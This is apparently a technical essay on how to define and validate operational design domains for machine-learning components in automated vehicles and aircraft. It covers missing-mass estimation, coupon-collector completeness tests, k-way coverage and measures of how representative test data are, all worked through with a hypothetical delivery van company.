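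Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found this pattern on nine datasets. In their tests on six image datasets with a 1% budget and 3% contamination, the false-exclusion rate fell to 0.5%, and a clean calibration set would have caught about 1.5 times as many outside points. Deleting the most suspicious points without checking them raised false exclusion to 2.7%, because some of them were valid. Checking the 50 most suspicious points by hand and deleting only those outside the domain recovered nearly all the lost detection and kept false exclusion within the budget. The company could check the same number of its own points in an afternoon.

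### From normal operation to a safe domain

Data-driven ODDs rest on the argument that because the data came from normal operation, the region they occupy is the safe domain. This argument is fairly strong for an aircraft type with decades of service and a record of every incident, but it needs several further premises for a prototype.

One premise is that a condition is safe if the vehicle has operated in it. The kernel method gives every anchor an affinity of 1, whether the van drove past a school gate smoothly or missed a child by luck. Passing the gate every morning adds anchors around that condition, but no evidence that it is safe unless somebody also records what happened. To support this premise, the company would need data on outcomes as well as conditions, such as the 29 independent failure-free scenes that its own standard requires.

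The argument also assumes that conditions close to a safe one are safe. This is often reasonable, since a van that copes with 3 mm of rain will probably cope with 3.2 mm, but it fails wherever behaviour changes abruptly. A wet road at 1 °C is close to the same road at −1 °C, but the colder one may be covered in ice. A kernel wide enough to fill the gaps between ordinary temperatures will also fill the gap between these two, unless the company has a nearby scene labelled as outside the domain.

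Calling the region occupied by data *the* safe domain implies that conditions without data fall outside it. The aircraft tests contradict this, because large parts of the known domain had no recorded states. The claim is even weaker for one prototype, whose recordings leave out whole seasons.

The method also assumes that the labels are correct and that future conditions will resemble past ones. The kernel tests covered neither assumption, and Christensen and colleagues drew their test points from the same sources as their anchors. A single mislabelled anchor does more lasting harm than a mislabelled calibration scene because it creates a region of high affinity at the unsafe condition. Christensen and colleagues present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case, which seems appropriate.

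The last premise is that the parameters on the axes must include everything that matters. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, points out that the limits engineers set for a whole system do not always match the limits that matter in a learned component's data. If the company never records tyre wear, a van with new tyres and a van with bald ones occupy the same point and get the same affinity, which more anchors would only raise.

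### Earlier categories from aviation

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts operational data by how they relate to the ODD. This scheme helps explain how a boundary comes to be wrong, though it does not draw one. The paper's example is a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet.

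| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Possible boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correctly inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | None |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at −1,300 ft | None, if the component handles the limit |
| Corner case | A vertex of the domain, or an impossible combination of limits | Standing still at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists | False inclusion, if separate ranges admit the impossible combination |
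| Outlier | Outside the ODD as written | Mach 0.45, which heavy cargo aircraft can reach | False exclusion, if the aircraft should be covered |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft | False inclusion |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but a missing one would exclude it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | False inclusion |

(Statisticians, including Bashari and colleagues, use "inlier" for a perfectly good point, almost the opposite of its meaning here.)

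The cargo aircraft example shows that an outlier can result from a mistake in the ODD rather than in the data. Discarding every unusual point would hide the mistake, so Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers and revise the domain where necessary. They also separate the domain of the component from the smaller domain of the model inside it. In their example, there is too little take-off data for airports below sea level, so the model covers only altitudes from zero upwards, while the surrounding component must still handle lower ones. The delivery company could treat rare conditions such as fog in the same way, keeping them in the van's ODD but handling them with something other than the learned model.

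Inliers and novelties are harder to detect because they look like nominal data. Comparing two independent sensors can reveal an altitude recorded with a missing zero, but this check can't be used for warm air if nobody has listed temperature as a parameter. In the example, the component responds to Mach 0.3 as if it were Mach 0.225, and both values lie well inside the envelope. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may never detect a novelty, since any feature the monitor could recognise would already be among the parameters. Sometimes a novelty can be detected because the component's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, the developers have to find the missing parameter themselves, either before or after the aircraft encounters its effects.

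## Estimating what the data have missed

The delivery company's 3,000 scenes will lack some of the conditions its vans will meet, however carefully it draws its boundary. Completeness is the degree to which the data include every kind of condition that occurs in the TOD. The unseen share, which statisticians call the missing mass, is the probability that the next situation in operation has a combination of conditions absent from the data.

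Completeness counts kinds of condition, while the unseen share weights them by how often they occur. If all 189 of the company's listed combinations occur in the town, its data are 95% complete by a simple count, but the unseen share depends on how common the nine missing ones are. The unseen share is also easier to estimate, because the company does not need to know how many combinations exist. (The word "completeness" has other uses. For example, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, use it for data that are free of gaps, such as a missing vehicle trajectory.)

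Most of the formulas below require scenes that are independent and drawn in the same way as the situations the vans will meet later. The company's scenes meet neither condition, because they come from only 30 drives in one summer. The results for 3,000 independent scenes are therefore a best case for the company.

### A condition that never appeared

Suppose the company has a tag for hail and no scene carries it. With *n* independent scenes, the 95% upper limit on hail's share of driving is, as before, the value of *p* that satisfies:

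(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives this derivation. Doctors use the rule for complications that no patient in a trial has had yet.

Even with the 0.1% limit for 3,000 scenes, a fleet that meets 5,000 independent situations a day could drive through hail five times a day. The limit also applies only to one condition that the company chose before looking at the data.

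### The Good–Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate of the whole unseen share while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The company can derive it by removing each scene in turn and checking whether the remaining 2,999 contain the same combination. They lack it only if the combination occurs exactly once in the full dataset. Since 45 combinations occur once, 45 of the 3,000 checks find no match, and the estimate is 45/3,000 = 1.5%.

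The number of combinations seen exactly once in *n* scenes, divided by *n*, estimates the probability that the next scene contains a combination not yet seen. A combination of frequency *p* is absent from *n* scenes and then appears in the next one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. It occurs exactly once in *n* scenes with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*. Summed over all combinations, this difference makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

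Together, the nine combinations the company never recorded probably account for about 1.5% of driving in the recorded months, or one scene in 67.

This estimate has a wide guaranteed margin. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a bound that holds for any distribution of conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unseen share is no more than

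(combinations seen once)/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For 3,000 scenes and 95% confidence, the second term is 9.2 percentage points, so the upper limit is 10.7%. The typical error is much smaller. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most 0.617/*n*, so for 3,000 scenes the root-mean-square error is at most about 1.4 points. By calculation, the error comes close to that limit when about two-fifths of the scenes are single sightings. The company has far fewer single sightings, so its error is probably smaller.

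Small estimates can still be wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent in relative terms for every distribution. A safety case that depends on whether the unseen share is 0.1% or 0.2% needs further assumptions or new data.

The Good–Turing estimate can be too low when many scenes come from the same drive. If fog occurs on only one drive but lasts for all 100 of its scenes, it produces no single sightings and so adds nothing to the estimate. The company can correct for this by leaving out one drive at a time and counting the scenes whose combination appears in no other drive. Suppose that, besides the 45 single sightings, another 20 combinations occur several times but only within one drive, and account for 195 scenes. The count is then 240 of the 3,000 scenes, which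 raises the estimate from 1.5% to 8%. The higher figure is the better estimate of the share of scenes in a new drive that will show a combination missing from the data.

### Checking against fresh data

As a simpler check, the company can fix its list of 180 recorded combinations, collect new scenes and count how many show a combination that is not on the list. The chance that each new independent scene shows an unlisted combination is the unseen share, so the count gives an ordinary binomial interval for that share.

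Suppose 15 of 1,000 new scenes show an unseen combination. The estimate is again 1.5%, and the one-sided 97.5% upper limit is about 2.5%, because if 2.5% of all scenes had unseen combinations, a sample of 1,000 would include 15 or fewer of them only about one time in forty. This limit is far tighter than the 10.7% from the original 3,000 scenes, because the general bound used there has to allow for the same scenes both defining the list and testing it.

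Fresh data can also reveal sampling bias, which the Good–Turing estimate cannot detect. If the company draws the 1,000 scenes from a full year of driving, the result applies to that year, even though the list came from one summer. Snow and wet leaves might raise the count from 15 to 80, which would raise the estimated unseen share to 8%.

The new scenes have to be independent of one another, so 100 scenes from each of ten drives would not qualify. One scene from each of 1,000 drives would be ideal, but collecting them could take years for a company with one van.

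The company will want to add the new combinations to its list afterwards. The 2.5% limit remains valid, since a longer list can only lower the unseen share. But to claim a lower limit for the longer list, the company has to collect another fresh set.

### The coupon-collector test

Road-vehicle researchers have also approached the question through the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of stickers someone must buy to complete an album. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) turns it into a rule for when to stop collecting data. Types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, take the place of the stickers.

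The test starts with the observed frequency of each known type. It adds one hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, say 0.001, and scales the others down so that the frequencies still sum to one. A computer draws types at random with these frequencies until it has drawn each at least once, and repeats this many times. The required sample size is the number of draws within which 95% of the runs finish. If the real dataset is larger than that and no new type has appeared, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete down to the chosen frequency.

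When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation gives about the same result as the rule of three. For a frequency of 0.001, Hauer and colleagues calculated 2,991 samples with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45, while the rule of three gives 3/0.001 = 3,000. In another invented distribution, 15 of the 30 known types had frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The required sample rose to 46,007 because those known types also had to appear in it.

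In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the test to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They cut the recordings into three-second scenes, each with one target vehicle and up to eight neighbours, and trained a neural network to sort them into categories. For a new category of frequency 0.001, the required sample was 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The training set contained 9,841 scenes, enough to pass the test with 64 categories but not with 128 or 253.

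Undiscovered categories probably explain little of the jump. A category seen once in 9,841 scenes has an estimated frequency of about 0.0001. A 95% chance of drawing it again requires about 29,500 draws, or three times 9,841. With two such categories, a 95% chance of drawing both requires about 36,200. These figures are close to the published ones, so it is plausible that the 128-category catalogue had one category with a single scene and the 253-category catalogue had two. The same assumption fits the results for a rarer hypothetical category.

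| Known categories | Frequency of the hypothetical category | Categories assumed to have one scene | Calculated sample | Published sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 29,500 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 0.001 | 2 | 36,200 | 35,773 |
| 128 | 0.0001 | 1 | 36,500 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 0.0001 | 2 | 40,300 | 39,144 |

If this is right, most of the required sample is needed only to see a known category a second time, which the company does not need to do. The probability that a single category of frequency 0.001 appeared in none of the 9,841 scenes is only about 1 in 19,000.

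Roßberg and colleagues describe their results as approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations when their formula required trillions. The reduction probably matters little. They set the permitted error at 0.01, apparently meaning a hundredth of one scene, whereas Hauer and colleagues allowed 1% of the average number of draws. By Hauer and colleagues' standard, fewer than 40,000 simulations would have been enough.

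A bigger problem for using the frequencies is that Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that keeping the lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third of the scenes. This helps to train the network, but real motorway traffic contains far fewer lane changes. A category with a frequency of 0.001 in the balanced data could be much rarer or more common on the road.

### One hidden category or a hundred

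Roßberg and colleagues infer with 95% confidence that a dataset of the required size contains every category more frequent than the chosen threshold. This holds if there is one hidden category, because the simulation adds only one.

Suppose there are 100 hidden categories, each with a frequency of 0.001, which together make up a tenth of all driving. After 3,000 independent draws, each category has about a 95% chance of having been seen, so about five are still missing on average. The chance of having seen all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

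The company can correct for this by replacing 3/*n* with ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*, where *k* is the number of categories that might be hidden. The company rarely knows *k*, but Painsky also proves a limit that holds for any number of hidden categories. The table applies each limit to independent scenes at 95% confidence.

| Possible hidden categories | Upper limit on the most frequent one after 3,000 scenes | Scenes needed to lower the limit to 0.1% |
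|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 7,600 |
| Any number | 0.29% | 9,900 |

Allowing for any number of hidden categories roughly triples the data needed, which is a modest increase given that it removes an assumption nobody can check.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to data that record only whether each category was present in each sampling unit. This suits the delivery company, which can treat a whole drive as one unit and need not assume that scenes within a drive are independent. With 30 drives and 100 possible conditions, a condition that never appeared could still occur on up to 22% of drives. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 760 drives. The paper also gives tighter limits that use the observed counts, and rules for stopping data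 collection once the limit falls below a chosen threshold.

The unseen share alone cannot distinguish many extremely rare missing combinations from one moderately common one, so it helps to also have an upper limit on how frequent any missing combination could be. If the company's unseen share really is 1.5% and no missing combination is more frequent than 0.29%, at least six combinations must be missing, and looking for one big omission would be the wrong approach.

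### How much field data is enough

The tests so far concern missing categories, but a dataset can also contain too few examples within a category. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for braking. From 60 hours of driving by 20 people, they extracted about 2,800 braking events and described each by its average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed. They estimated the distribution of these three values with kernel density estimation, and measured the data's completeness by the expected error of that estimate.

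The number of events needed depended heavily on whether deceleration was assumed to be independent of the other two values. With that assumption, about 800 events were enough to reach an error of 0.003. Without it, they estimated that they would need about 28,000, ten times as many as they had. For rare, extreme braking, they recommend an error of about 0.001. Extending their fitted curves that far gives roughly 50,000 events with the assumption and more than ten million without it. Such a long extrapolation is very rough, but it suggests that nobody will settle the question by recording alone.

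De Gelder and colleagues identified missing scenario classes as an instance of the "unseen species problem" from ecology and left the problem for later work. Five years later, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp proposed several measures of coverage, but still listed measuring completeness and measuring how far an ODD covers the TOD as future research.

More recent work has focused on collecting more scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European project that lets users search many scenario databases as if they were one, partly to find rare scenarios. Pooling should lower the unseen share, but counting single sightings across the databases requires making their tags consistent first. Developers still have no accepted way to decide when to stop collecting. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study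 of testing at several companies, practitioners said it remained unclear when they had covered enough. Statisticians have had usable estimates of the unseen share for decades, so part of the difficulty must be deciding what to count.

### How the tags shape the answer

Finer categories lower the coverage of listed combinations and raise the unseen share. Scenes whose combination is absent from the data remain unseen when a tag is added, and some scenes whose combination was present become unseen too. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) note in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* that *n* independent yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ scenario classes, so the number of classes that can be missing grows quickly.

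If 30 of the company's combinations occur exactly twice and a new tag for low sun splits each pair, the number of combinations seen only once rises from 45 to at least 105, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 1.5% to at least 3.5%. The estimate would be 100% if the company tagged each scene with its exact time, because every scene would be unique, and zero if it put all scenes in a single category.

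A low unseen share therefore means little unless the company can defend its categories. A reasonable rule is to separate conditions in which the van might behave differently and merge the rest. This requires knowledge of the van that counting scenes does not provide. Roßberg and colleagues also found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

Scenes can also be compared by similarity instead of being sorted into categories. Maurer's *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) treats a new observation as unseen if no earlier one lies within a chosen distance of it. The Good–Turing estimate then becomes the share of scenes with no close neighbour in the rest of the data. Yi's *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (2026) studies the probability that the next observation resembles something seen only once, or only a few times, and proves that overlap between neighbourhoods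 increases the worst-case error by no more than a constant factor. Yi's work could help the company estimate how often its vans will rely on very little evidence. But the company still has to choose the distance, and a larger distance makes the data look more complete.

Counting tagged scenes cannot reveal a condition that has no tag. If the company has no tag for low sun, its annotators will file a scene full of glare under "dry, urban, day", a combination with plenty of examples. The scene adds nothing to the unseen share estimated from the original data, and a fresh-data check would also count it as familiar. Wrong tags can inflate that share by creating false single sightings. The company can find those by checking the 45 scenes by hand, but it has no similar list to check for a missing tag.

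Automatic sorting has the same weakness. The network that Roßberg and colleagues trained assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, and would do so even for a scene unlike any seen on the motorway before. More recording in the same place may not help either. Hauer and colleagues observe that someone who keeps collecting data in the flatlands is unlikely to discover the scenarios common in the mountains.

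## Coverage and representativeness

Coverage is the fraction of conditions on a list that the data or tests include. The delivery company can therefore raise its 95% coverage either by recording more of the listed combinations or by shortening the list. Anyone who relies on the figure needs to know how many conditions are on the list, how many of them the data or tests include, and how the company drew up the list.

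### Full combinations and pairs

The strictest kind of coverage counts every joint setting of all the conditions, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of 20 conditions with three values each, which have 3²⁰ joint settings, or about 3.5 billion, too many to test in full.

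Cheng and colleagues propose *k*-projection coverage, or *k*-way coverage, instead. The tester lists only the joint settings within each group of *k* conditions. For *k* = 2, the 20 conditions form 190 pairs with nine settings each, or 1,710 settings in all. Each test covers one setting from every pair, so covering all 1,710 takes far fewer than 1,710 tests. For *k* = 3, there are 1,140 groups with 27 settings each, or 30,780 settings. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260, which would be right for nine settings per group.)

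*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes driving by five conditions with two values each, which gives 32 full combinations. Six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values from different conditions but leave 26 of the full combinations untested.

| Test | Weather | Road | Time | Traffic | Speed (km/h) |
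|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Motorway | Day | Light | Up to 50 |
| 2 | Adverse | Urban | Night | Heavy | Over 50 |
| 3 | Adverse | Urban | Night | Light | Up to 50 |
| 4 | Adverse | Motorway | Day | Heavy | Over 50 |
| 5 | Clear | Urban | Day | Heavy | Up to 50 |
| 6 | Clear | Motorway | Night | Light | Over 50 |

These tests include all 40 settings of two conditions, so 2-way coverage is 100%. They include 56 of the 80 settings of three conditions (70%) and only 6 of the 32 full combinations (19%). For instance, no test has adverse weather on a motorway at night, although every pair of those conditions occurs in at least one test. These tests will not reveal a failure that occurs only when all three coincide.

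### Impossible combinations and unequal ones

If the vehicle never drives faster than 50 km/h on urban roads, eight of the 32 combinations are impossible, including test 2. Full-combination coverage would then rise from 6/32 (19%) to 5/24 (21%), even though one fewer test counts. Pair coverage would fall from 40/40 to 38/39, because test 2 was the only one with heavy traffic at night. Repeating test 2 at a lower speed would raise full-combination coverage to 6/24 and pair coverage to 39/39.

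Removing impossible combinations is correct, but it also gives the company an easy way to improve its figure. Declaring five of its nine missing combinations impossible would raise its coverage from 95% to 98% without any new recordings. The company should therefore have a physical or legal reason for each removal. It can remove heavy snow at 35 °C, but it should not remove a combination just because the van never encountered it. When rules exclude some combinations, computing full-combination coverage exactly is very hard, as Cheng and colleagues prove. For pairs, a program only has to check whether each setting is possible.

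Counting combinations also treats them all as equally important. If each is weighted by exposure instead, coverage is one minus the unseen share. The table does this with the illustrative frequencies that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give for their 32 combinations.

| Choice of six tests | Full combinations | Pair settings | Share of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six tests above | 19% | 40 of 40 | 20% |
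| The six commonest combinations | 19% | 27 of 40 | 44% |
| The six rarest combinations | 19% | 29 of 40 | 6% |

The six most common combinations cover the most driving but include no adverse weather. A tester who considered only exposure could leave out the conditions in which the vehicle is most likely to fail.

Cheng and colleagues use importance weights instead. Experts give each value of a condition a weight, and the number of scenes required for a combination of values is the product of their weights. If night and rain each have a weight of 3, their combination requires nine scenes.

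Schallau and colleagues show how much coverage depends on the choice of denominator. They classified 113,767 segments of simulated urban driving. Coverage was 100% when they counted only features of the road layout and signs, 48% when they added other traffic, and 26% for the complete classification, which also includes weather and time of day. In the classification with 48% coverage, 15 classes contained 75% of the segments, so tests of only those classes would cover three-quarters of the simulated driving but about 4% of the classes.

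The complete classification left 3,702 classes unseen, too many to examine one by one. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five, such as overtaking at a red light, or a stop sign in heavy traffic. A test team can review all five and decide which can really happen.

### Covering the domain and describing the recordings

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish two types of coverage for scenarios extracted from recorded driving. Type I coverage measures how much of the ODD the scenarios cover, and Type II coverage measures how much of the recorded driving they describe.

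They measure Type I coverage with tags, such as "truck", and scenario categories, such as another vehicle cutting in:

coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number required for each tag-category pair. The sum runs over all pairs. Taking the minimum prevents extra examples of a common pair from making up for a shortage of a rare one.

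De Gelder and colleagues applied this to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, using 18 tags, 10 categories and more than 200,000 scenarios. Coverage was 100% for *n* = 10 and, based on their published counts, about 97% for *n* = 100, although the scarcest pair had only 12 scenarios. All 18 tags describe the type, position, relative speed or manoeuvre of nearby vehicles. None describes weather or light, so the 100% figure would be the same even if every recording had been made in sunshine.

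The simplest Type II measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. On highD it was about 75%, because in the remaining moments no other vehicle did anything that fitted the ten categories. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that very general categories, such as "driving on motorway", can also give 100% while missing important details. Scenarios the software detects by mistake also raise the figure.

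Scoring well on both types is difficult because a developer who adds categories to describe more of the recordings also adds pairs that need examples, and the new categories are often rare. On highD, each extra category would add 18 pairs. De Gelder and colleagues have not determined what values are high enough, and they expect this to depend on context.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) later proposed a measure similar to Type I coverage for checking which road contexts appear in a route planner's training data.

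De Gelder and colleagues also point out that covering the ODD does not show that the ODD covers the TOD. Suppose the delivery company's ODD contains 80% of the driving its vans will do, and its tests cover 95% of the driving inside the ODD. The tests then cover only 76% of all the driving. To find the 80% figure, the company needs driving data collected without regard to the ODD's boundary, such as a full year of delivery records from its ordinary vans. More thorough testing inside the ODD would not provide that data.

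### Full coverage in the wrong proportions

A dataset is representative if conditions appear in it in the same proportions as in the TOD. Full coverage does not ensure this, because a test set with one scene from each combination of conditions gives a thunderstorm at night as much weight as a dry afternoon.

In Wiesbrock's dog-and-cat example, both testers had full coverage, and they measured 94% and 86% instead of 90.7% only because their proportions were wrong. Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of proportions are:

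D(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

Here *p_i* is the share of condition *i* in the tests and *q_i* is its share in operation. The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets have no conditions in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of conditions. The tester with 90% cats was 0.329 away from the German mix, which has 57.1% cats, and the tester with 10% cats was 0.471 away from it.

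The distance limits the error in an average score. Let *s_i* be the score under condition *i*, with lowest value *m* and highest value *M*. The shares in each set add up to 1, so subtracting *m* from every score does not change the difference between the averages:

Σ_i p_i s_i − Σ_i q_i s_i = Σ_i (p_i − q_i)(s_i − m)

The positive differences *p_i* − *q_i* add up to *D*, and each is multiplied by at most *M* − *m*. The negative differences can only reduce the total. The test average therefore exceeds the true average by at most *D*(*M* − *m*). Swapping *p* and *q* gives the same limit for an underestimate.

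The scores in Wiesbrock's example are 95% for cats and 85% for dogs, a range of 10 points. The limits on the two testers' errors are 3.3 and 4.7 points, and their actual errors equal these limits. The error always equals the limit when there are only two conditions, and is usually smaller when there are more.

It rains during 6% of the delivery company's recorded driving but 10% of its driving over the year, a distance of 0.04. If the van detects 98% of pedestrians in dry weather and 80% in rain, the summer recordings overstate its yearly detection rate by 0.04 × 18 percentage points, or about 0.7 points.

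The limit holds only if the score for each condition is the same in the tests as in operation. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) calls a version of this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every case within a combination should have the same probability of failure, and testers should keep dividing combinations until this is true. If "rain" means drizzle in the tests and sleet in operation, the error can be large even when the proportions match exactly.

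### Correcting the mix

The testers could have corrected their results without collecting more images, by weighting their scores for cats and dogs by the German proportions. But weighting makes the results less precise. The tester with 900 cats had only 100 dogs, so the weighted average has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images in the German proportions. Weighting also requires tests in every combination, because a combination without tests has no score to weight.

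This makes it possible to test rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur and still calculate a fair average. But an average may be the wrong measure for the safety case. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock would therefore test each group against the limit separately, with all other conditions in the proportions that apply to that group. The company could do the same for wet nights if it promises that the van works on them.

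*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a procedure for checking both the proportions and the coverage of a dataset, based on the objectives of EASA, the European aviation safety agency. It checks representativeness before completeness, on the grounds that adding data to correct the proportions would invalidate an earlier completeness check. However, combinations already covered stay covered when scenes are added. Adding scenes to fill gaps seems a more serious problem, because it changes the proportions that were checked first. Developers who follow this procedure need to check the proportions again after filling the gaps, or keep separate datasets for the two checks.

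Random sampling requires many tests to achieve both coverage and representativeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that random sampling provides coverage in expectation, while EASA's wording implies an exhaustive guarantee. Covering just 32 equally common combinations takes about 130 random tests on average, and more if their frequencies are unequal.

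### A frequency model for railways

Matching or weighting the proportions requires knowing how often each combination occurs. Few developers have enough data to estimate thousands of joint frequencies directly. Wiesbrock proposes building them from simpler information and demonstrates the method for automatic train operation.

Wiesbrock starts with an ontology that lists what a train can meet, including types of track, signals, road crossings and weather. The method divides each property into classes, such as sharp and gentle curves, and gives each class a marginal frequency, which is how often it occurs regardless of everything else. Wiesbrock then states how the properties depend on each other, and an algorithm finds a joint distribution that keeps the marginal frequencies and fits these dependencies as closely as possible. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

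Suppose it is cold 40% of the time and snows 5% of the time, and the only stated dependency is that it never snows in warm weather. The marginal frequencies and this rule determine all four joint frequencies.

| Combination | If independent | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, snow | 2% | 5% |
| Warm, snow | 3% | 0% |
| Cold, no snow | 38% | 35% |
| Warm, no snow | 57% | 60% |

The two columns have the same marginal frequencies, but the total variation distance between them is 0.06. A developer who checked only how often it was cold and how often it snowed would not notice the difference.

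Many dependencies are less strict. Temperature tends to rise towards midday and fall in the evening, so Wiesbrock draws a curve of typical temperature against time of day. The algorithm finds the joint distribution closest to this curve without changing the marginal frequencies. This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. A noise setting allows for unusually cold afternoons. Similarly, Wiesbrock can state that high-speed lines usually have gentler track curves than urban lines without filling in a table of probabilities for every type of line. If someone later splits a class in two, the algorithm recalculates the joint frequencies.

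The completed model can generate test cases in the right proportions, and Wiesbrock also uses it to decide when to end testing. Both uses depend on the frequencies entered into the model. Wiesbrock suggests taking these from weather services, railway institutes and published statistics, but the railway model is a demonstration, and many of its values are simplifying assumptions. For example, it gives left and right curves equal frequencies and leaves out that cars tend to slow down near a crossing.

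Published statistics may also describe the wrong population. A weather service can tell the delivery company how many hours it rains in a year, but the company needs the share of its driving that takes place in rain. If its vans run only during the day, and more often before Christmas, the two figures can differ even if the weather service's figure is correct.

When the assumed frequencies are wrong, the test average estimates performance in the wrong domain. Its expected error is at most the distance between the assumed and true frequencies multiplied by the range of scores. Running more tests with the same frequencies would not reduce this error.

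Rough frequencies can still be useful. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians and has a developer-reported accuracy of about 95.5%. When they gave all combinations equal weight, the measured accuracy clearly differed from that figure. It was much closer when they used marginal frequencies, either taken from the dataset or estimated from web statistics and their own experience, and closer still when they added estimated dependencies. However, they drew every test set from the network's training data and compared the results with the developer's figure. The experiment therefore shows that estimated frequencies can reproduce the average for a dataset, which is easier than predicting performance on a street.

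### Treating the frequencies as unknown

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues try to include uncertainty about the TOD in the measure of representativeness. Their work extends methods such as OASISS, a framework from the University of Warwick and the AI company Wayve for testing driving datasets. They compare only conditions that lie in both the ODD and the TOD.

1. They divide the domain into categories and count how many of *n* operational scenes fall into each one. The count for category *i* is *k_i*.
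2. They choose a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of frequencies. It has a best guess *y_i* for each category and a strength *s*, which is the number of scenes that the guess is worth.
3. They combine the guess with the counts. The expected frequency of category *i* is (*s y_i* + *k_i*)/(*s* + *n*).
4. Since the right strength is uncertain, they repeat the calculation for the lowest and highest plausible values of *s*. The distances between the resulting frequencies and those of the test suite form an interval.

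For example, if the company guesses that it rains during 10% of driving and then finds rain in 6 of 100 operational scenes, giving the guess a strength of 5 produces an estimate of 6.2%, and a strength of 20 produces 6.7%. The guess can come from traffic surveys, weather archives or experts. If the company has no such information, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would start with equal frequencies for all categories.

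The paper's worked example uses the 32 combinations of weather, road, time, traffic and speed, with a test suite of 1,600 scenarios. The suite deliberately gives difficult conditions extra weight, such as 1.4 times the usual weight for adverse weather. With *s* between 5 and 20, the total variation distance from the estimated TOD was between 0.0011 and 0.0045. The paper concludes that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

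That distance is surprisingly small for a suite with deliberate oversampling. The published distances suggest that the operational counts may be the suite's own counts. If so, the data would match the suite exactly, only the prior would create a difference, and the distance would be proportional to *s*/(*s* + 1,600).

| Prior strength *s* | Published distance | 0.366 × *s*/(*s* + 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
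| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

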